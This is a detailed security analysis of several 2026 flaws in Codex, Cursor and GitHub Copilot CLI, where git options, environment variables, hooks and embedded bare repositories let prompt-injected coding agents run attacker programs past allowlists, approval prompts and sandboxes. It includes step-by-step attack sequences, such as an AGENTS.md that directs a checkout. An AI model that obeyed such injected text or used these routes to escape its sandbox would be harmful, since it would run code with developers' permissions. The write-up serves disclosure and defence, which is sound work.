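However, Codex is open source, so anyone could read the patch. An OpenAI developer with the username viyatb-oai committed it on 2 February under the title *fix: unsafe auto-approval of git commands*, with Traut as co-author. More than five months before Pillar's post, the description named the options that could write files. An attacker who followed the repository could have learned much more than a user who read only the release notes.

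### What needed approval after the patch

The patch kept all five subcommands on the allowlist but made the checker read the rest of the command. Version 0.95.0 stopped auto-approving the following forms.

| Part of the command | What it can do |
|---|---|
| `--output` | Write git's output to a file |
| `--ext-diff` or `--textconv` | Start helper programs named in the configuration |
| `--exec` | Name a program to run, in git commands that support it |
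| `--paginate` | Start a pager |
| `-c` or `--config-env` | Override a configuration setting for one run |
| `git branch` with anything except a few listing options | Create, rename or delete a branch |

Only the `--output` restriction was necessary to stop Pillar's attack. The developers wrote in a comment that Codex should always ask the user about configuration overrides because no sandbox applies. The `git branch` restriction fixed a simpler mistake. Codex had classified deleting a branch as safe because it checked only the word `branch`.

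OpenAI used an allowlist of options for `git branch` but a denylist for `status`, `log`, `diff` and `show`. Anthropic had once used a denylist for `git ls-remote`.

Fogel had also suggested blocking the options that control the wording of git's output. OpenAI didn't block them, which seems reasonable, since text that only appears on the screen can't change a configuration file. The patch also didn't adopt Fogel's suggestion to turn off external comparison programs whenever Codex runs `git diff`. A plain `git diff` therefore stayed on the list and would still start a program named in the configuration if that setting had got there some other way.

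The changes initially covered less on Windows, where Codex has a separate list of safe commands. According to the patch's description, a common git policy will come later. The patch also removed `cargo check` from the safe list. That command checks whether a Rust project compiles, but it can run the project's build scripts while doing so.

### One restriction removed, another added

The February patch also added forced pushes, branch deletions and forced removal of untracked files to the list of dangerous git commands. Codex was to ask before running these even when the user had given it full access to the machine.

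The patch's additions to the dangerous-command list lasted less than two weeks. McKinney (2026), in *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks*, explains that Codex had begun to block harmless work, such as a forced push that first checks whether somebody else has changed the branch. The change of 13 February removed every git command from the list, including `git reset` and `git rm`, which had been there before the patch. It kept the code that separates safe display commands from the rest, so the fix for GitPwned remained in place.

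The patch had also loosened one rule. Git's `-C` option runs git as if it had been started in a different folder, where another repository configuration may apply. The old checker looked for the subcommand immediately after `git`, so a command with `-C` there didn't qualify as safe. The new checker, which was meant to understand more commands, skipped over `-C` to find the subcommand, and one of the patch's tests checks that Codex approves such a command. OpenAI reversed this in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April.

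### From a safe list to the sandbox

For several months after the patch, commands on the safe list could still run outside the sandbox. Rapoport found a related fix in version 0.136.0, from May or June 2026. Before that fix, Codex could use `cat` to read a file that an administrator had explicitly blocked, because `cat` counted as safe and could run outside the sandbox that enforced the block. The same release changed Codex's own `/diff` feature. Both `/diff` and the separate flaw CVE-2026-19592 involve git commands that Codex runs for itself.

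OpenAI removed the safe-command list in version 0.149.0, on 20 August 2026. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, quotes the developers as saying that in a project marked as untrusted, Codex now asks before every command unless an explicit rule allows it. In other projects, the usual settings let commands run without a prompt if they stay inside the sandbox.

Codex may still run `git show` without asking, but it no longer runs the command outside the sandbox just because of its name. With `.git` read-only, an attempt to write the repository configuration fails whichever option the attacker uses, even if the checker doesn't recognise that option. The user loses this protection by turning off the sandbox and giving Codex full access.

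The change also removed an option for cautious users. Crosley points out that under the retired policy, Codex could edit a project but had to ask before running any command that could change something. Under the replacement setting, Codex doesn't ask about such commands when they stay inside the sandbox. To restore those prompts, a user has to write rules for particular commands or make the whole sandbox read-only.

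User-written rules can also bring back the weakness of the built-in list, which approved commands by name and ran them outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules* describes rules that match the beginning of a command and can let it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A rule that allows everything beginning with `git show` would therefore have the same weakness. OpenAI's own engineers use rules of this general kind, which OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says allow common benign commands to run without approval and outside the sandbox.

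Users can limit the risk by adding stricter rules, because Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the documentation for version 0.167.0, from November, also covers rules that require fresh human approval.

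## Cursor: an approved git command in an altered environment

CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in Cursor, meant that a developer could approve a plain `git branch` and git would start an attacker's program, because an earlier command had changed an environment variable that git reads. Checking the text of the git command could not have revealed the attack. In the Claude Code and Codex cases, a better checker could have caught the problem because the command's text contained the option that caused the harm. Lisichkin disclosed the Cursor flaw for Pillar Security on 14 January 2026, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3.

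### Commands that start no program

Cursor's agent asks for approval before running each terminal command by default. Users can switch to a mode that runs some commands automatically. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the flaw affects only that mode, and only when the allowlist is turned on.

Cursor applied two checks, the user's allowlist and a check on its servers for whether a command contained an executable program.

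Most commands, including `git`, are programs stored in files on disk. A few are shell built-ins, which the shell runs itself "without invoking another program", according to GNU's Bash manual. One of them is `export`, which sets a variable and passes it to every program the shell starts afterwards. It has to be built in because a separate program would get its own copy of the variables and could change only that copy, which would disappear when the program finished.

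Lisichkin found six shell built-ins that Cursor ran without asking: `export`, `readonly`, `unset`, `typeset`, `declare` and `local`. All create, change, lock or remove variables. Docker later explained that the checker was looking for programs on disk, which built-ins are not.

A command that only sets a variable can change what the next program does. There is still some sense in running it without a prompt, because the command itself deletes nothing and sends nothing over the network, and prompting for every such command would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, such as pointing a test at a different database.

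Emptying the allowlist didn't stop the built-ins from running without a prompt, because the server-side check classed them as safe regardless of what was on the list. A user with an empty list would reasonably expect Cursor to ask before running any command.

### From a changed variable to a different program

The attack began with prompt injection, for example through a web page that the agent read. The injected text led the agent to run a shell built-in that changed the pager variable, which Cursor allowed without asking the user for approval. The shell kept the new value, so when `git branch` later ran in the same shell, git used the program the attacker had chosen to display its output. Pillar's demonstration opened the calculator, as its Codex demonstration did.

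Nizry's test of the pager setting in Claude Code had failed because git had no terminal to write to. Pillar's demonstration worked, so Cursor presumably gave git a terminal.

This variable can change what a git command does even when no attacker is involved. *Commands Broken in Integrated Terminal Due to PAGER Setting*, an August 2025 bug report on Cursor's forum, reports that Cursor set the variable in its terminal to a shell command that passed on only the first 10,000 lines of output. When the user asked git for a list of its subcommands, the terminal showed a "command not found" error for each name on the list. The shell had apparently tried to run the help text. Cursor probably only wanted to keep long output manageable, but its setting broke an ordinary git command without the user having changed anything.

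The altered variable is harder to notice than the altered configuration file in the Codex attack, which erased the repository's other settings. It exists only in the memory of the running shell and the programs started from it, so `git status` and `git diff` don't show it. It disappears when the shell closes and doesn't affect a terminal window that the developer opened separately. But once the attacker's program starts, it runs with the developer's permissions and can make lasting changes.

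Turning off git's pager with the command-line option listed in git's *pager.txt* would block this route, but not others. Lisichkin mentions other variables that could trigger the same kind of attack but need more action from the user, and git also has a variable that names an external program for generating diffs. To block them all, a vendor would have to find every variable that can start a program, for git and for every other tool the agent uses.

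### An older technique

Lisichkin built on the security company elttam's *Hacking with Environment Variables*, which Pillar dates to 2020. The company had worked on a system where it could set environment variables for a scripting-language interpreter but couldn't choose which program ran or control any file on disk. It read the manuals and source code of several interpreters and found ways to make Perl and Python run arbitrary commands through variables alone. Its methods for Node.js and PHP worked under tighter conditions, and it found no general method for Ruby.

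In Lisichkin's view, this research posed little practical threat at the time because an attacker needed direct access to the victim's machine, and anyone with that access had simpler options. Coding agents removed the need for direct access, since text from a stranger can now lead an agent to set the variables and run the commands.

The first half of that argument is too strong. The elttam post discusses an earlier attack on Kibana, a data-visualisation program that runs on a server, in which a flaw let an attacker set environment variables and so run commands. The attacker therefore did not always need direct access, but needed some other flaw to set the variables. In Cursor, setting a variable was a normal feature, and the agent would do it without asking anyone.

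### Approving the command and approving its context

There are two ways for the git command to run after the variable has changed.

In one case, `git branch` isn't on the allowlist, so Cursor asks the developer to approve it. The prompt shows exactly the command that will run, but reading it more carefully wouldn't help, because the text is harmless and doesn't include the altered variable. The command's effect also depends on the variables, folder and configuration that git will read, and Cursor doesn't ask the developer about those.

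In the other, the developer has already allowlisted `git`, so the whole attack takes place without Cursor asking for approval. Lisichkin lists the git route among the "one-click" attacks, which need one approval from the user, but points out that allowlisting the command removes that step. Many developers allowlist `git` because they use it so often, so an attacker who assumes it is allowlisted has a good chance of being right.

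Some of the variants that Lisichkin reported needed no git command at all.

The two situations differ less than they seem to. Refusing the command would stop the attack in the first situation, but a developer has no reason to refuse `git branch`. An attentive person might still see the prompt and wonder why an agent that is supposed to be editing a web page would list branches. That is a weak safeguard because agents run display commands all the time.

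Asking the developer for approval would have been useful earlier, when the agent changed the variable. Even then, the developer would need to know that a pager setting can hold a whole command. The value might reveal the attack, because a program unrelated to displaying text would look odd there.

### From the report to version 2.3

Pillar reported the flaw on 11 August 2025, and Cursor acknowledged it the same month. In September Cursor called it a "systemic issue" and said it had "two major initiatives underway". Lisichkin doesn't say what the initiatives were.

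Other reports from the same period support Cursor's description. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), from early August, describes a flaw in versions before 1.3 that let an attacker use the shell's syntax for nesting commands to place a second command inside an allowlisted one. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a similar result with different syntax in versions from 1.3.4 up to but not including 2.0, so the first fix had not made the checker reliable at reading nested commands. A perfect parser would have fixed both flaws, but it would not have been enough to fix the one Pillar found, because Cursor also had to decide that a command that only sets a variable can be dangerous.

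Lisichkin considers Cursor's initial sandbox mitigation incomplete because it addressed particular triggers but left the general weakness in place.

Pillar's timeline puts the fix in January 2026, but Cursor's forum lists the announcement of version 2.3 under 22 December 2025. The rollout was gradual, and users in a forum thread still had version 2.2.44 in copies dated 24 December. Many people may therefore not have received the fix until January. Alternatively, Cursor may have changed the check on its servers separately from the editor.

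The release notes, Cursor's *Layout Customization and Stability Improvements*, describe version 2.3 as a holiday release for bug fixes and don't mention the flaw. Vendors often withhold such details until most users have updated, and this flaw went undisclosed for about three weeks. During that time, a user who put off a release about window layouts could not have known that it also fixed a flaw that allowed code to run on their machine.

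### What the fix changed

Cursor now asks for approval whenever the server-side parser can't classify a command. Before the fix, a command that the check didn't recognise as an executable could run without approval. Anthropic's Claude Code has the same default and also asks about commands that set certain variables.

The fix stops the first step of the attack from running silently. It doesn't change how Cursor treats the git command that follows, and Lisichkin warns that users remain at risk if they rely on predictable allowlists. An attacker who can guess that `git` is on the list needs only another way to alter what git reads, such as a repository configuration that names a pager. A developer who gets tired of approval prompts for `export` and adds it to the allowlist would probably bring back much of the old behaviour.

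Cursor responded to this concern with new security guidelines that discourage allowlists, and Cursor's *Agent Security* calls the feature best-effort. The product still includes allowlists, however. Cursor's documentation from June 2026, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), describes a newer mode called Auto-review, which runs allowlisted commands immediately, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier for review. An allowlisted git command therefore never reaches the classifier, which might otherwise have connected it with a suspicious change made just before.

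Lisichkin would go further and replace allowlists with an isolated environment in which agents can run any command. The post also recommends keeping variables separate between agent sessions, so that a change made in one can't affect the next. That would limit how long an altered variable lasts, but it wouldn't stop an attack in which both commands run in the same session.

Isolation also has limits. Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents and so has an interest in Lisichkin's conclusion, but it concedes that inside its product the attack would still change the variable and `git branch` would still start the attacker's program. The program couldn't read the developer's private key file, because that file stays outside the sandbox. But it could use the key, subject to the network rules, through a connection that Docker forwards for commands such as `git push`. By default, it could also change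 the project's files on the developer's own disk.

### Why the scores are 7.2 and 9.8

Cursor's advisory rates the flaw 7.2 (high), while the National Vulnerability Database rates it 9.8 (critical). *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), a copy of the database entry's history, records that the 9.8 score was added on 3 February. Intruder, a security company, lists both scores with the metric values used to calculate them.

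| | Cursor's advisory | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Special conditions needed | Yes | Not a separate question |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Known exploits | None reported | Not part of the score |
| Score | 7.2 | 9.8 |

The row on known exploits accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 points, far more than the disagreement over complexity. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) gives the same version 4.0 answers without that row, and the score is 9.2. If Cursor had left out the row and also chosen low complexity and no special conditions, the score would have been 9.3. The remaining half point comes from the different formulas in the two versions.

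FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), reserves "Unreported" for flaws with no known attacks and no publicly available demonstration code. That answer was out of date almost at once, because Pillar published working examples on the day the CVE appeared. The answer for a public demonstration would have put the score between 7.2 and 9.2. FIRST leaves this question to the organisations that use the software, since the answer changes over time, and expects vendors to publish the score without it. NVD also leaves such factors out of its own scores, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*.

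Attack complexity affects the score more under version 3.1. If the database had agreed with Cursor that the attack was complex, its score would have been 8.1 instead of 9.8. FIRST counts an attack as complex if the attacker must get around a security measure, however many attempts that takes. A model's training to refuse injected instructions might count as such a measure, which would support Cursor's rating. The database's rating fits the checker better, because Cursor let the built-ins through every time.

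Both scorers rated the flaw as requiring no user interaction. That is true of the variants that Lisichkin calls "zero-click", which needed no approval even with an empty allowlist, and of the git route if `git` is on the allowlist. If the developer has to approve `git branch`, that would count as user interaction, because FIRST's examples include accepting a prompt, and the version 3.1 score for that route alone would be 8.8. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation of the flaw when the CVE appeared.

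## Cursor: git hooks that ran at a later command

Another Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-26268, let an attacker leave code in a file that could run days later, when somebody used an ordinary git command. The altered variable in CVE-2026-22708, by contrast, disappeared when the shell closed. Cursor fixed CVE-2026-26268 in version 2.5 in February 2026. On 28 April, Novee Security published its own description under the same CVE.

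Cursor describes an agent that writes a git hook into the developer's repository, while Novee describes a hook that is already in a project the developer clones, which the agent only triggers. Press reports have largely merged the two, although preventing the agent from writing hooks does little against a hook that is already there.

### A hook written by the agent

MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), which reproduces Cursor's advisory, reports that an agent misled by prompt injection could write to "improperly protected" git settings, including hooks. Code written there would then run outside the sandbox the next time git triggered it. The record classifies the weakness as missing authorization, meaning that Cursor didn't check whether the agent was allowed to make the change.

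Cursor had introduced the sandbox in version 2.0 as an alternative to ever more detailed allowlists. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command could read most of the disk but write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and it had no network access. A repository's `.git` directory is normally inside the project folder, so a rule that allows writing anywhere in the project also allows writing hooks.

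The advisory doesn't spell out an attack, but it implies this sequence:

1. The attacker supplies text that the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a bug report.
2. The agent saves a script as a git hook or changes the repository configuration. The sandbox permits this because the file is inside the project.
3. Nothing happens for a while. The developer may end the session and close the editor.
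4. Somebody runs the git command that triggers the hook, and git starts the script with that person's rights.

The attacker can choose which Git event triggers the hook. Besides the pre-commit and post-checkout hooks, Git's manual lists a post-merge hook, which runs after a merge or pull, and a pre-push hook, which runs before commits go to a server. Most developers trigger at least one of these events every working day, so the hook would usually run soon.

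A user is most likely to notice the attack at step 2, if the editor shows what the agent is doing, because an agent asked to fix a page layout has no reason to touch `.git`. Afterward, `git status` and `git diff` don't list the new hook, because git doesn't treat the contents of `.git` as project files. Adding a hook also erases nothing unless the project already had one for the same event, whereas the Codex attack erased the repository's other settings. At step 4 the user probably sees only a normal commit.

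### Why the sandbox didn't confine the hook

An operating system applies a sandbox to a running program, not to the files it leaves behind. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor's sandbox on macOS limits a command and every program that descends from it. If a sandboxed agent runs `git commit`, git starts the hook inside the same sandbox, so the hook can't reach the network or write outside the project either.

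When the developer types `git commit` in an ordinary terminal, git and the hook it starts run with the permissions of the developer's shell, which was never in the sandbox. Git doesn't check whether a sandboxed agent wrote the hook.

| Who runs the git command | What limits the hook |
|---|---|
| The agent, inside the sandbox | The agent's sandbox |
| The agent, after the user lets the command run outside the sandbox | Only the user's own rights |
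| The developer, in a terminal or with the editor's commit button | Only the user's own rights |

The case in the middle row could easily occur in normal work. Sandboxed commands had no network access by default, so an agent asked to publish its changes needed approval to run `git push` outside the sandbox. A developer who approved that command would also have started any pre-push hook. The approval prompt would have shown the whole command but not the hook, just as it showed `git branch` but not the altered pager.

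Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* describes CVE-2026-48124, a related Cursor flaw involving hook configuration, which Cursor fixed in version 3.0.0. It argues that a vendor should ask whether anything outside the sandbox will later execute a file, rather than whether the agent may write it. Cohen and colleagues describe the same pattern in several findings, where the agent wrote only permitted files, which a program outside the sandbox later trusted.

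Pillar's test would be too strict if a vendor applied it to every file. Developers also run a project's build scripts and tests outside the sandbox, and writing them is part of an agent's job. Changes to git hooks are easier to forbid because few tasks require them. They are also harder to review, since a new hook doesn't appear in `git diff` as a changed test does.

### A hook that arrives with the project

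The Hacker News gives the clearest account of Novee's route:

1. The attacker publishes a project that contains a bare repository with a hook in it. The project also includes `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents.
2. The developer clones the project, opens it in Cursor and makes a harmless request, such as asking for an explanation of the code.
3. The agent follows the instructions in `AGENTS.md`, goes to the embedded repository and runs `git checkout` there.
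4. Git treats that folder as a repository in its own right and runs its post-checkout hook.

The attacker supplied both the script and the instruction that leads to it, and the hook runs during the same session. The agent doesn't write a hook or change a setting here.

Accounts of this attack disagree about which hook it used. Assaf Levkovich, the Novee researcher, refers to a pre-commit hook, and CSO Online's *Critical Cursor bug could turn routine Git into RCE* (2026) describes a checkout triggering it. According to Git's manual, a checkout triggers the post-checkout hook, while the pre-commit hook runs during a commit. The sequence in The Hacker News therefore works as described, but the pre-commit version would also need a commit. The Hacker News also attributes to Cursor's advisory the detail that an agent sets up a bare repository, but the advisory doesn't mention this.

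The user has more chances to notice this attack than the first one. Before opening the project, a careful developer could spot a folder full of git's internal files or read `AGENTS.md`. Later, the `git checkout` command would look out of place, because an agent doesn't need to switch branches in a subfolder to explain code. Levkovich argues that neither the user nor the agent can see what the project's instructions have triggered. That is true of the hook, which doesn't appear in the command, but Cursor can display the checkout command or ask the user about it.

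Whether Cursor asked before running `git checkout`, which can replace the project's files, depended on the user's settings. By default, Cursor asked before every terminal command. Sandbox mode was less strict. According to a reply to *Cursor Able to git commit with out user permission in sandbox mode* (2025), a bug report on Cursor's forum about version 2.0.69, this mode was known to bypass the allowlist for git commands.

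A checkout that ran this way would still have been inside the sandbox, along with its hook. Novee's attack could give full access to the machine only if the agent ran the command outside the sandbox, for example because the user had turned the sandbox off. This was probably common, since Haugland reports in February 2026 that only a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox.

### Why cloning alone isn't enough

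Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* reports that attackers could take over a programmer's computer just by getting the programmer to clone a project. HEAL Security's *Cursor AI Coding Agent Vulnerability Allow Attackers to Execute Code*, a repost from Cyber Security News, makes the same claim and adds that the victim doesn't have to take any extra steps.

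Neither Cursor nor Novee supports this. Levkovich describes an agent that runs `git checkout` "as part of fulfilling a routine request", so the developer must at least have opened the project and asked for something. CSO Online, which received Novee's post before publication, writes that the developer "cloned and interacted with" the repository. HEAL Security's own article later mentions a user request. The attack described in Cursor's advisory doesn't involve cloning.

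`git clone` normally runs a post-checkout hook when it finishes, so the claim has some basis. But git looks for that hook in the new repository's own hooks folder, which it fills from templates on the developer's machine. The attacker's embedded repository is only a set of copied files at that point, so its hooks don't run.

Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* quotes the company Manifold Security as saying of a related attack that "cloning a hostile URL does nothing". That attack needs a prepared `.git` directory, which cloning does not copy. But Novee's embedded repository survives cloning, so it remains dangerous if an agent later runs git inside it.

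Cursor's advisory says that "no user interaction was required", which may have contributed to the error. The phrase refers to the last step, in which git runs a hook without prompting the user.

### What version 2.5 protects

Cursor's notes for the release, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, don't mention the flaw, just as the notes for version 2.3 didn't mention the previous one. They announce finer controls over which files and network addresses a sandboxed command can reach. The release also removed the Dotfile Protection setting, which had caused unexpected approval prompts when the agent edited files whose names begin with a dot.

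Haugland's post appeared on 18 February, five days after the CVE, and shows that the macOS sandbox blocks writes to a repository's `.git/config` file and its hooks folder. It has to protect both because a setting in `.git/config` can change where git looks for hooks. The protected files listed in Cursor's current documentation, the *sandbox.json reference*, also include `.git/info/attributes`, which affects how git handles particular files, and some files that configure the editor or coding agents, such as those in `.vscode`. Users can't switch these protections off in the sandbox's configuration file. Most other files in the project are writable by default.

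This blocks the route in Cursor's advisory at step 2, when the agent tries to save the hook. The protection also has to cover every tool that can change a file. Zed warns, for example, that its code editor's sandbox covers terminal commands but not the agent's separate editing tool. Cursor describes its listed paths as "always write-protected", which suggests that the rule applies to both terminal commands and editing tools, although the page mainly concerns sandboxed commands.

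Zed is stricter about git itself. According to Zed, a sandboxed command can't write to any of git's internal files, even if the user has allowed writing everywhere else. Codex also keeps the whole `.git` directory read-only. Cursor's shorter list of protected files is more convenient, because git has to write to `.git` whenever it records a commit. A Cursor agent can commit inside the sandbox, where any hook is confined too, while a Zed agent has to leave the sandbox to commit.

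The disadvantage is that Cursor has to identify every dangerous file correctly. NVIDIA's AI red team recommends blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, reported another escape from Cursor's sandbox through git settings in July but did not name a version that fixes it.

Write protection doesn't stop Novee's route because the hook arrives with the project, so the agent doesn't need to write it. Running the checkout inside the sandbox would confine the hook, and an approval prompt would let the user refuse the command. A user who has allowlisted all git commands may get neither protection, since Cursor's Auto-review mode runs those commands immediately.

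Novee also lists versions before 2.5 as affected, and Hackread reports that Novee's researchers worked with Cursor on the fix. Version 2.5 may therefore include a change that neither company has described. But Cursor has publicly documented a fix only for the agent's writes, so updating may not make embedded repositories safe. HEAL Security recommends reviewing projects with embedded repositories or unfamiliar agent instructions before letting the agent work on them. Git's `safe.bareRepository` setting is another safeguard that doesn't depend on Cursor's version.

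The fix applies to the editor. Lumia Security reported a git-hook flaw in BugBot, Cursor's code-review service, but the person who assessed the report closed it as out of scope.

### Why the scores are 8.1 and 9.9

Cursor rated CVE-2026-26268 at 8.1 (high), according to MITRE's record. The National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.9 (critical), according to Intruder. Both used CVSS 3.1 and agreed that the attack comes over the network, needs no user interaction and does full damage beyond the vulnerable component, that is, outside the sandbox. They disagreed about how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker already needs.

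When damage spreads beyond the component, version 3.1 uses a different calculation from the one for contained damage. The impact of a flaw that does full harm is about 6.05, and the score is 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), with the same rounding and cap. Keeping the other answers the same gives four possible scores:

| Attack complexity | High privileges needed | Low privileges needed |
|---|---|---|
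| High | 8.0 (Cursor's answers) | 8.5 |
| Low | 9.1 | 9.9 (the database's answers) |

Cursor's answers therefore produce a score of 8.0, not the 8.1 it published. With an exploitability of about 1.31, the unrounded result is 7.94. This probably explains why INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) and CSO Online give the score as 8.0, which isn't a third assessment of the flaw.

CSO Online also writes that Cursor contested the database's rating and issued its own instead, but Cursor's score was probably not a response to the 9.9. The CVE record already included Cursor's score when it was published on 13 February, and the database normally adds its analysis after publication. Cursor may have objected later.

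An attacker had to get the model to follow the injected text and then wait for the right git command, which supports Cursor's "high" complexity rating. A "low" rating is also defensible, because once the model followed the text, writing to an unprotected file was simple and repeatable.

The privilege ratings make more sense if the scorers treated the misled agent as the attacker, rather than a stranger who wrote a web page and has no rights on the developer's machine. The agent can already run commands, but the sandbox is supposed to limit its rights, so "low" seems more accurate than "high".

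Neither score fits Novee's route well, because the attacker needs no prior privileges but the developer has to open the project and make a request. With low attack complexity, those conditions would score 9.6 for a network attack or 8.6 for a local one, the same score GitPwned received for a local attack on Codex.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation when the CVE appeared and classified the attack as not automatable. CSO Online reported no sign of exploitation in late April either.

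## GitHub Copilot CLI: repositories hidden inside a project

CVE-2026-45033 allowed an ordinary `git status` in GitHub Copilot CLI to start an attacker's program if the agent ran the command in the wrong folder of a project. The attacker's settings were in a bare repository stored among the project's files. The attack didn't require an unusual option, an altered variable or an injected instruction. Novee's attack on Cursor also used an embedded repository, but the agent had to run a checkout there to trigger a hook. GitHub published its advisory on 11 May 2026, and version 1.0.43 of Copilot CLI contains the fix.

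### How git decides which repository to use

Developers rarely specify a repository when they run git, because git finds it by starting from the current folder. It looks there for a `.git` directory, and if there is none, it checks whether the folder itself is a bare repository. If neither check succeeds, git repeats both in each parent folder in turn and uses the first repository it finds. A developer can therefore run `git status` from several folders down in a project.

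This upward search also led to an earlier flaw, CVE-2022-24765. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes how one user of a shared machine could place a `.git` directory above the folder where another user was working. On Windows, a `.git` directory at the top of the C: drive could affect every git command that someone ran outside a repository. Git's ownership check now prevents this, but it doesn't stop a hidden repository in a clone, because the developer owns all the copied files.

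Git recognises a bare repository by its contents, so the folder can have an ordinary name such as `docs` or `theme`. In *Bare repositories in the working tree are a security risk*, Choo (2022) explains that any folder containing `HEAD`, `refs` and `objects` counts as one, whatever else is in it. `HEAD` points to the current branch, `refs` holds the branch names, and `objects` holds the stored history and files.

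Because the folder isn't called `.git`, a clone copies its `config` file like any other text file. Git applies the settings in that file only when somebody runs a git command inside the folder. The inner repository then uses the attacker's configuration, even though the outer one still gets its configuration from the developer's own git.

For example, suppose a website's code is in a folder called `shop`, and an attacker has hidden a bare repository in `shop/vendor/theme`. The same `git status` command uses different settings depending on where it starts:

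| Folder where git starts | Repository it uses | Who controls the settings |
|---|---|---|
| `shop` | `shop/.git` | The developer |
| `shop/src` | `shop/.git` | The developer |
| `shop/vendor/theme` | `shop/vendor/theme` | The attacker |
| `shop/vendor/theme/images` | `shop/vendor/theme` | The attacker |

### From a status call to the attacker's program

OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, lists three ways a hidden repository can enter a project. The developer may clone a project that already contains one, accept a pull request that adds one, or install a malicious or compromised dependency that includes one. In the last two cases the project may be the developer's own, so it can contain a hidden repository even if the developer trusts its authors.

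Suppose the developer then asks Copilot CLI why the website's theme displays badly. The agent goes into the theme's folder and runs `git status` to see whether any files have changed. Git finds the hidden repository, reads its configuration and starts the helper program named in the file-monitor setting, `core.fsmonitor`, to get a list of changed files. The program runs with the developer's permissions and can read credentials or change files. If it returns an error, git checks the files itself, so the output may look normal.

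`git diff` can start the same helper, because it also needs to know which files have changed. It can also start a program named in the setting `diff.external`, which git uses instead of its built-in comparison. GitHub's advisory mentions `core.fsmonitor` and more than 15 similar settings, including `diff.external`, `core.hooksPath` and `merge.tool`. Not all of them work with display commands. For example, `git status` doesn't start the program named in `merge.tool`, which is for resolving conflicts between branches.

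The file-monitor setting is especially useful to an attacker because many commands trigger it. In *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, Steven tested common operations and found that it ran during `git status`, `git add`, `git commit` and `git checkout`, among others. Unlike a hook, it doesn't depend on one particular event or on a file with execute permission.

For the attack to work, the agent or one of its tools has to start git inside the hidden repository. Git searches upward for a repository, so a command run in `shop` or `shop/src` doesn't find the one in `shop/vendor/theme`. Steven's example likewise labels `git status` safe at the top of the cloned project and dangerous in the malicious subfolder. The advisory warns about git operations "in or near the malicious directory", and the word "near" is misleading.

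That can happen even when the agent doesn't propose a git command. GitHub warns that Copilot CLI's search tools, `grep` and `glob`, may trigger git operations in subfolders. They might do this to find out which files git ignores, though the advisory gives no reason. In that case, a checker that reads only proposed shell commands would have no git command to examine.

### Why an approval prompt would have helped little

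As with the altered pager in Cursor, the command text was harmless, so approving `git status` each time would have given the developer little protection. A prompt that showed the folder might have helped, but only if the developer knew the folder contained a repository. Here, though, the harmful value was in a project file, which a careful reviewer could have found before starting the agent.

Many users would not have seen a prompt. An example in GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI allows every git command except `git push`. This exception prevents the agent from publishing changes without approval, but the attack works with commands that only read the project. Users can also save an approval for a whole repository. Deny rules override saved approvals, so a rule against `git status` would work, but few developers would want to block that command.

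Another Copilot CLI flaw from 2026 was closer to RyotaK's findings in Claude Code. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Github/Copilot package*, attackers could use Bash syntax for transforming variables to hide a command inside one that Copilot CLI classified as "read-only". A better command checker could have recognised the hidden command. The words `git status` don't reveal a hidden repository, but the checker could also have considered the folder, as Claude Code does when a command changes folders and then runs git.

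### What version 1.0.43 changed

Before the fix, Copilot CLI had no protection against git automatically discovering bare repositories. The patch sets git's `safe.bareRepository` option to `explicit`, so git no longer uses a bare repository just because it starts inside one. Copilot passes this value to git through several environment variables, which take precedence over every configuration file. In the Cursor case, an attacker also used an environment variable to change git's behavior.

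GitHub could instead have overridden the dangerous settings one by one. The command-line shell fish did this for `core.fsmonitor` in March 2022, in the git commands it runs to display a repository's status. This change is small but leaves the other settings in force. Steven quotes a 2017 Git mailing list message about the "high risk of missing an option" if developers have to mark each unsafe setting. Copilot's patch avoids this problem for hidden bare repositories, because git never applies their configuration.

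The environment variables affect only the programs that Copilot CLI starts, so they don't protect a developer who runs `git status` in the same folder from an ordinary terminal. Some terminals run git automatically to show the current branch beside the cursor, so just entering the folder may be enough to expose the developer. The option also doesn't cover an ordinary `.git` directory that arrived in a zip archive, because that isn't a bare repository.

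The advisory is inconsistent about which versions are affected. Its text gives the affected versions as "prior to 1.0.42", which would make 1.0.42 safe, but its package data lists 1.0.42 as vulnerable and it instructs users to install 1.0.43 or later. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45033* (2026) also lists every version before 1.0.43 as affected, so a user with 1.0.42 should update.

### Why the scores are 8.5 and 7.8

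GitHub rated the flaw 8.5 under CVSS version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45033* (2026) lists that score alongside 7.8 under version 3, and both count as high severity. The scores differ only because the two versions use different formulas, whereas the two scores for Cursor's flaws reflect a disagreement about the facts. GitLab lists the inputs behind the 7.8, and they match GitHub's. Both describe a local attack of low complexity by someone with low privileges, with no user interaction and full damage to the affected system.

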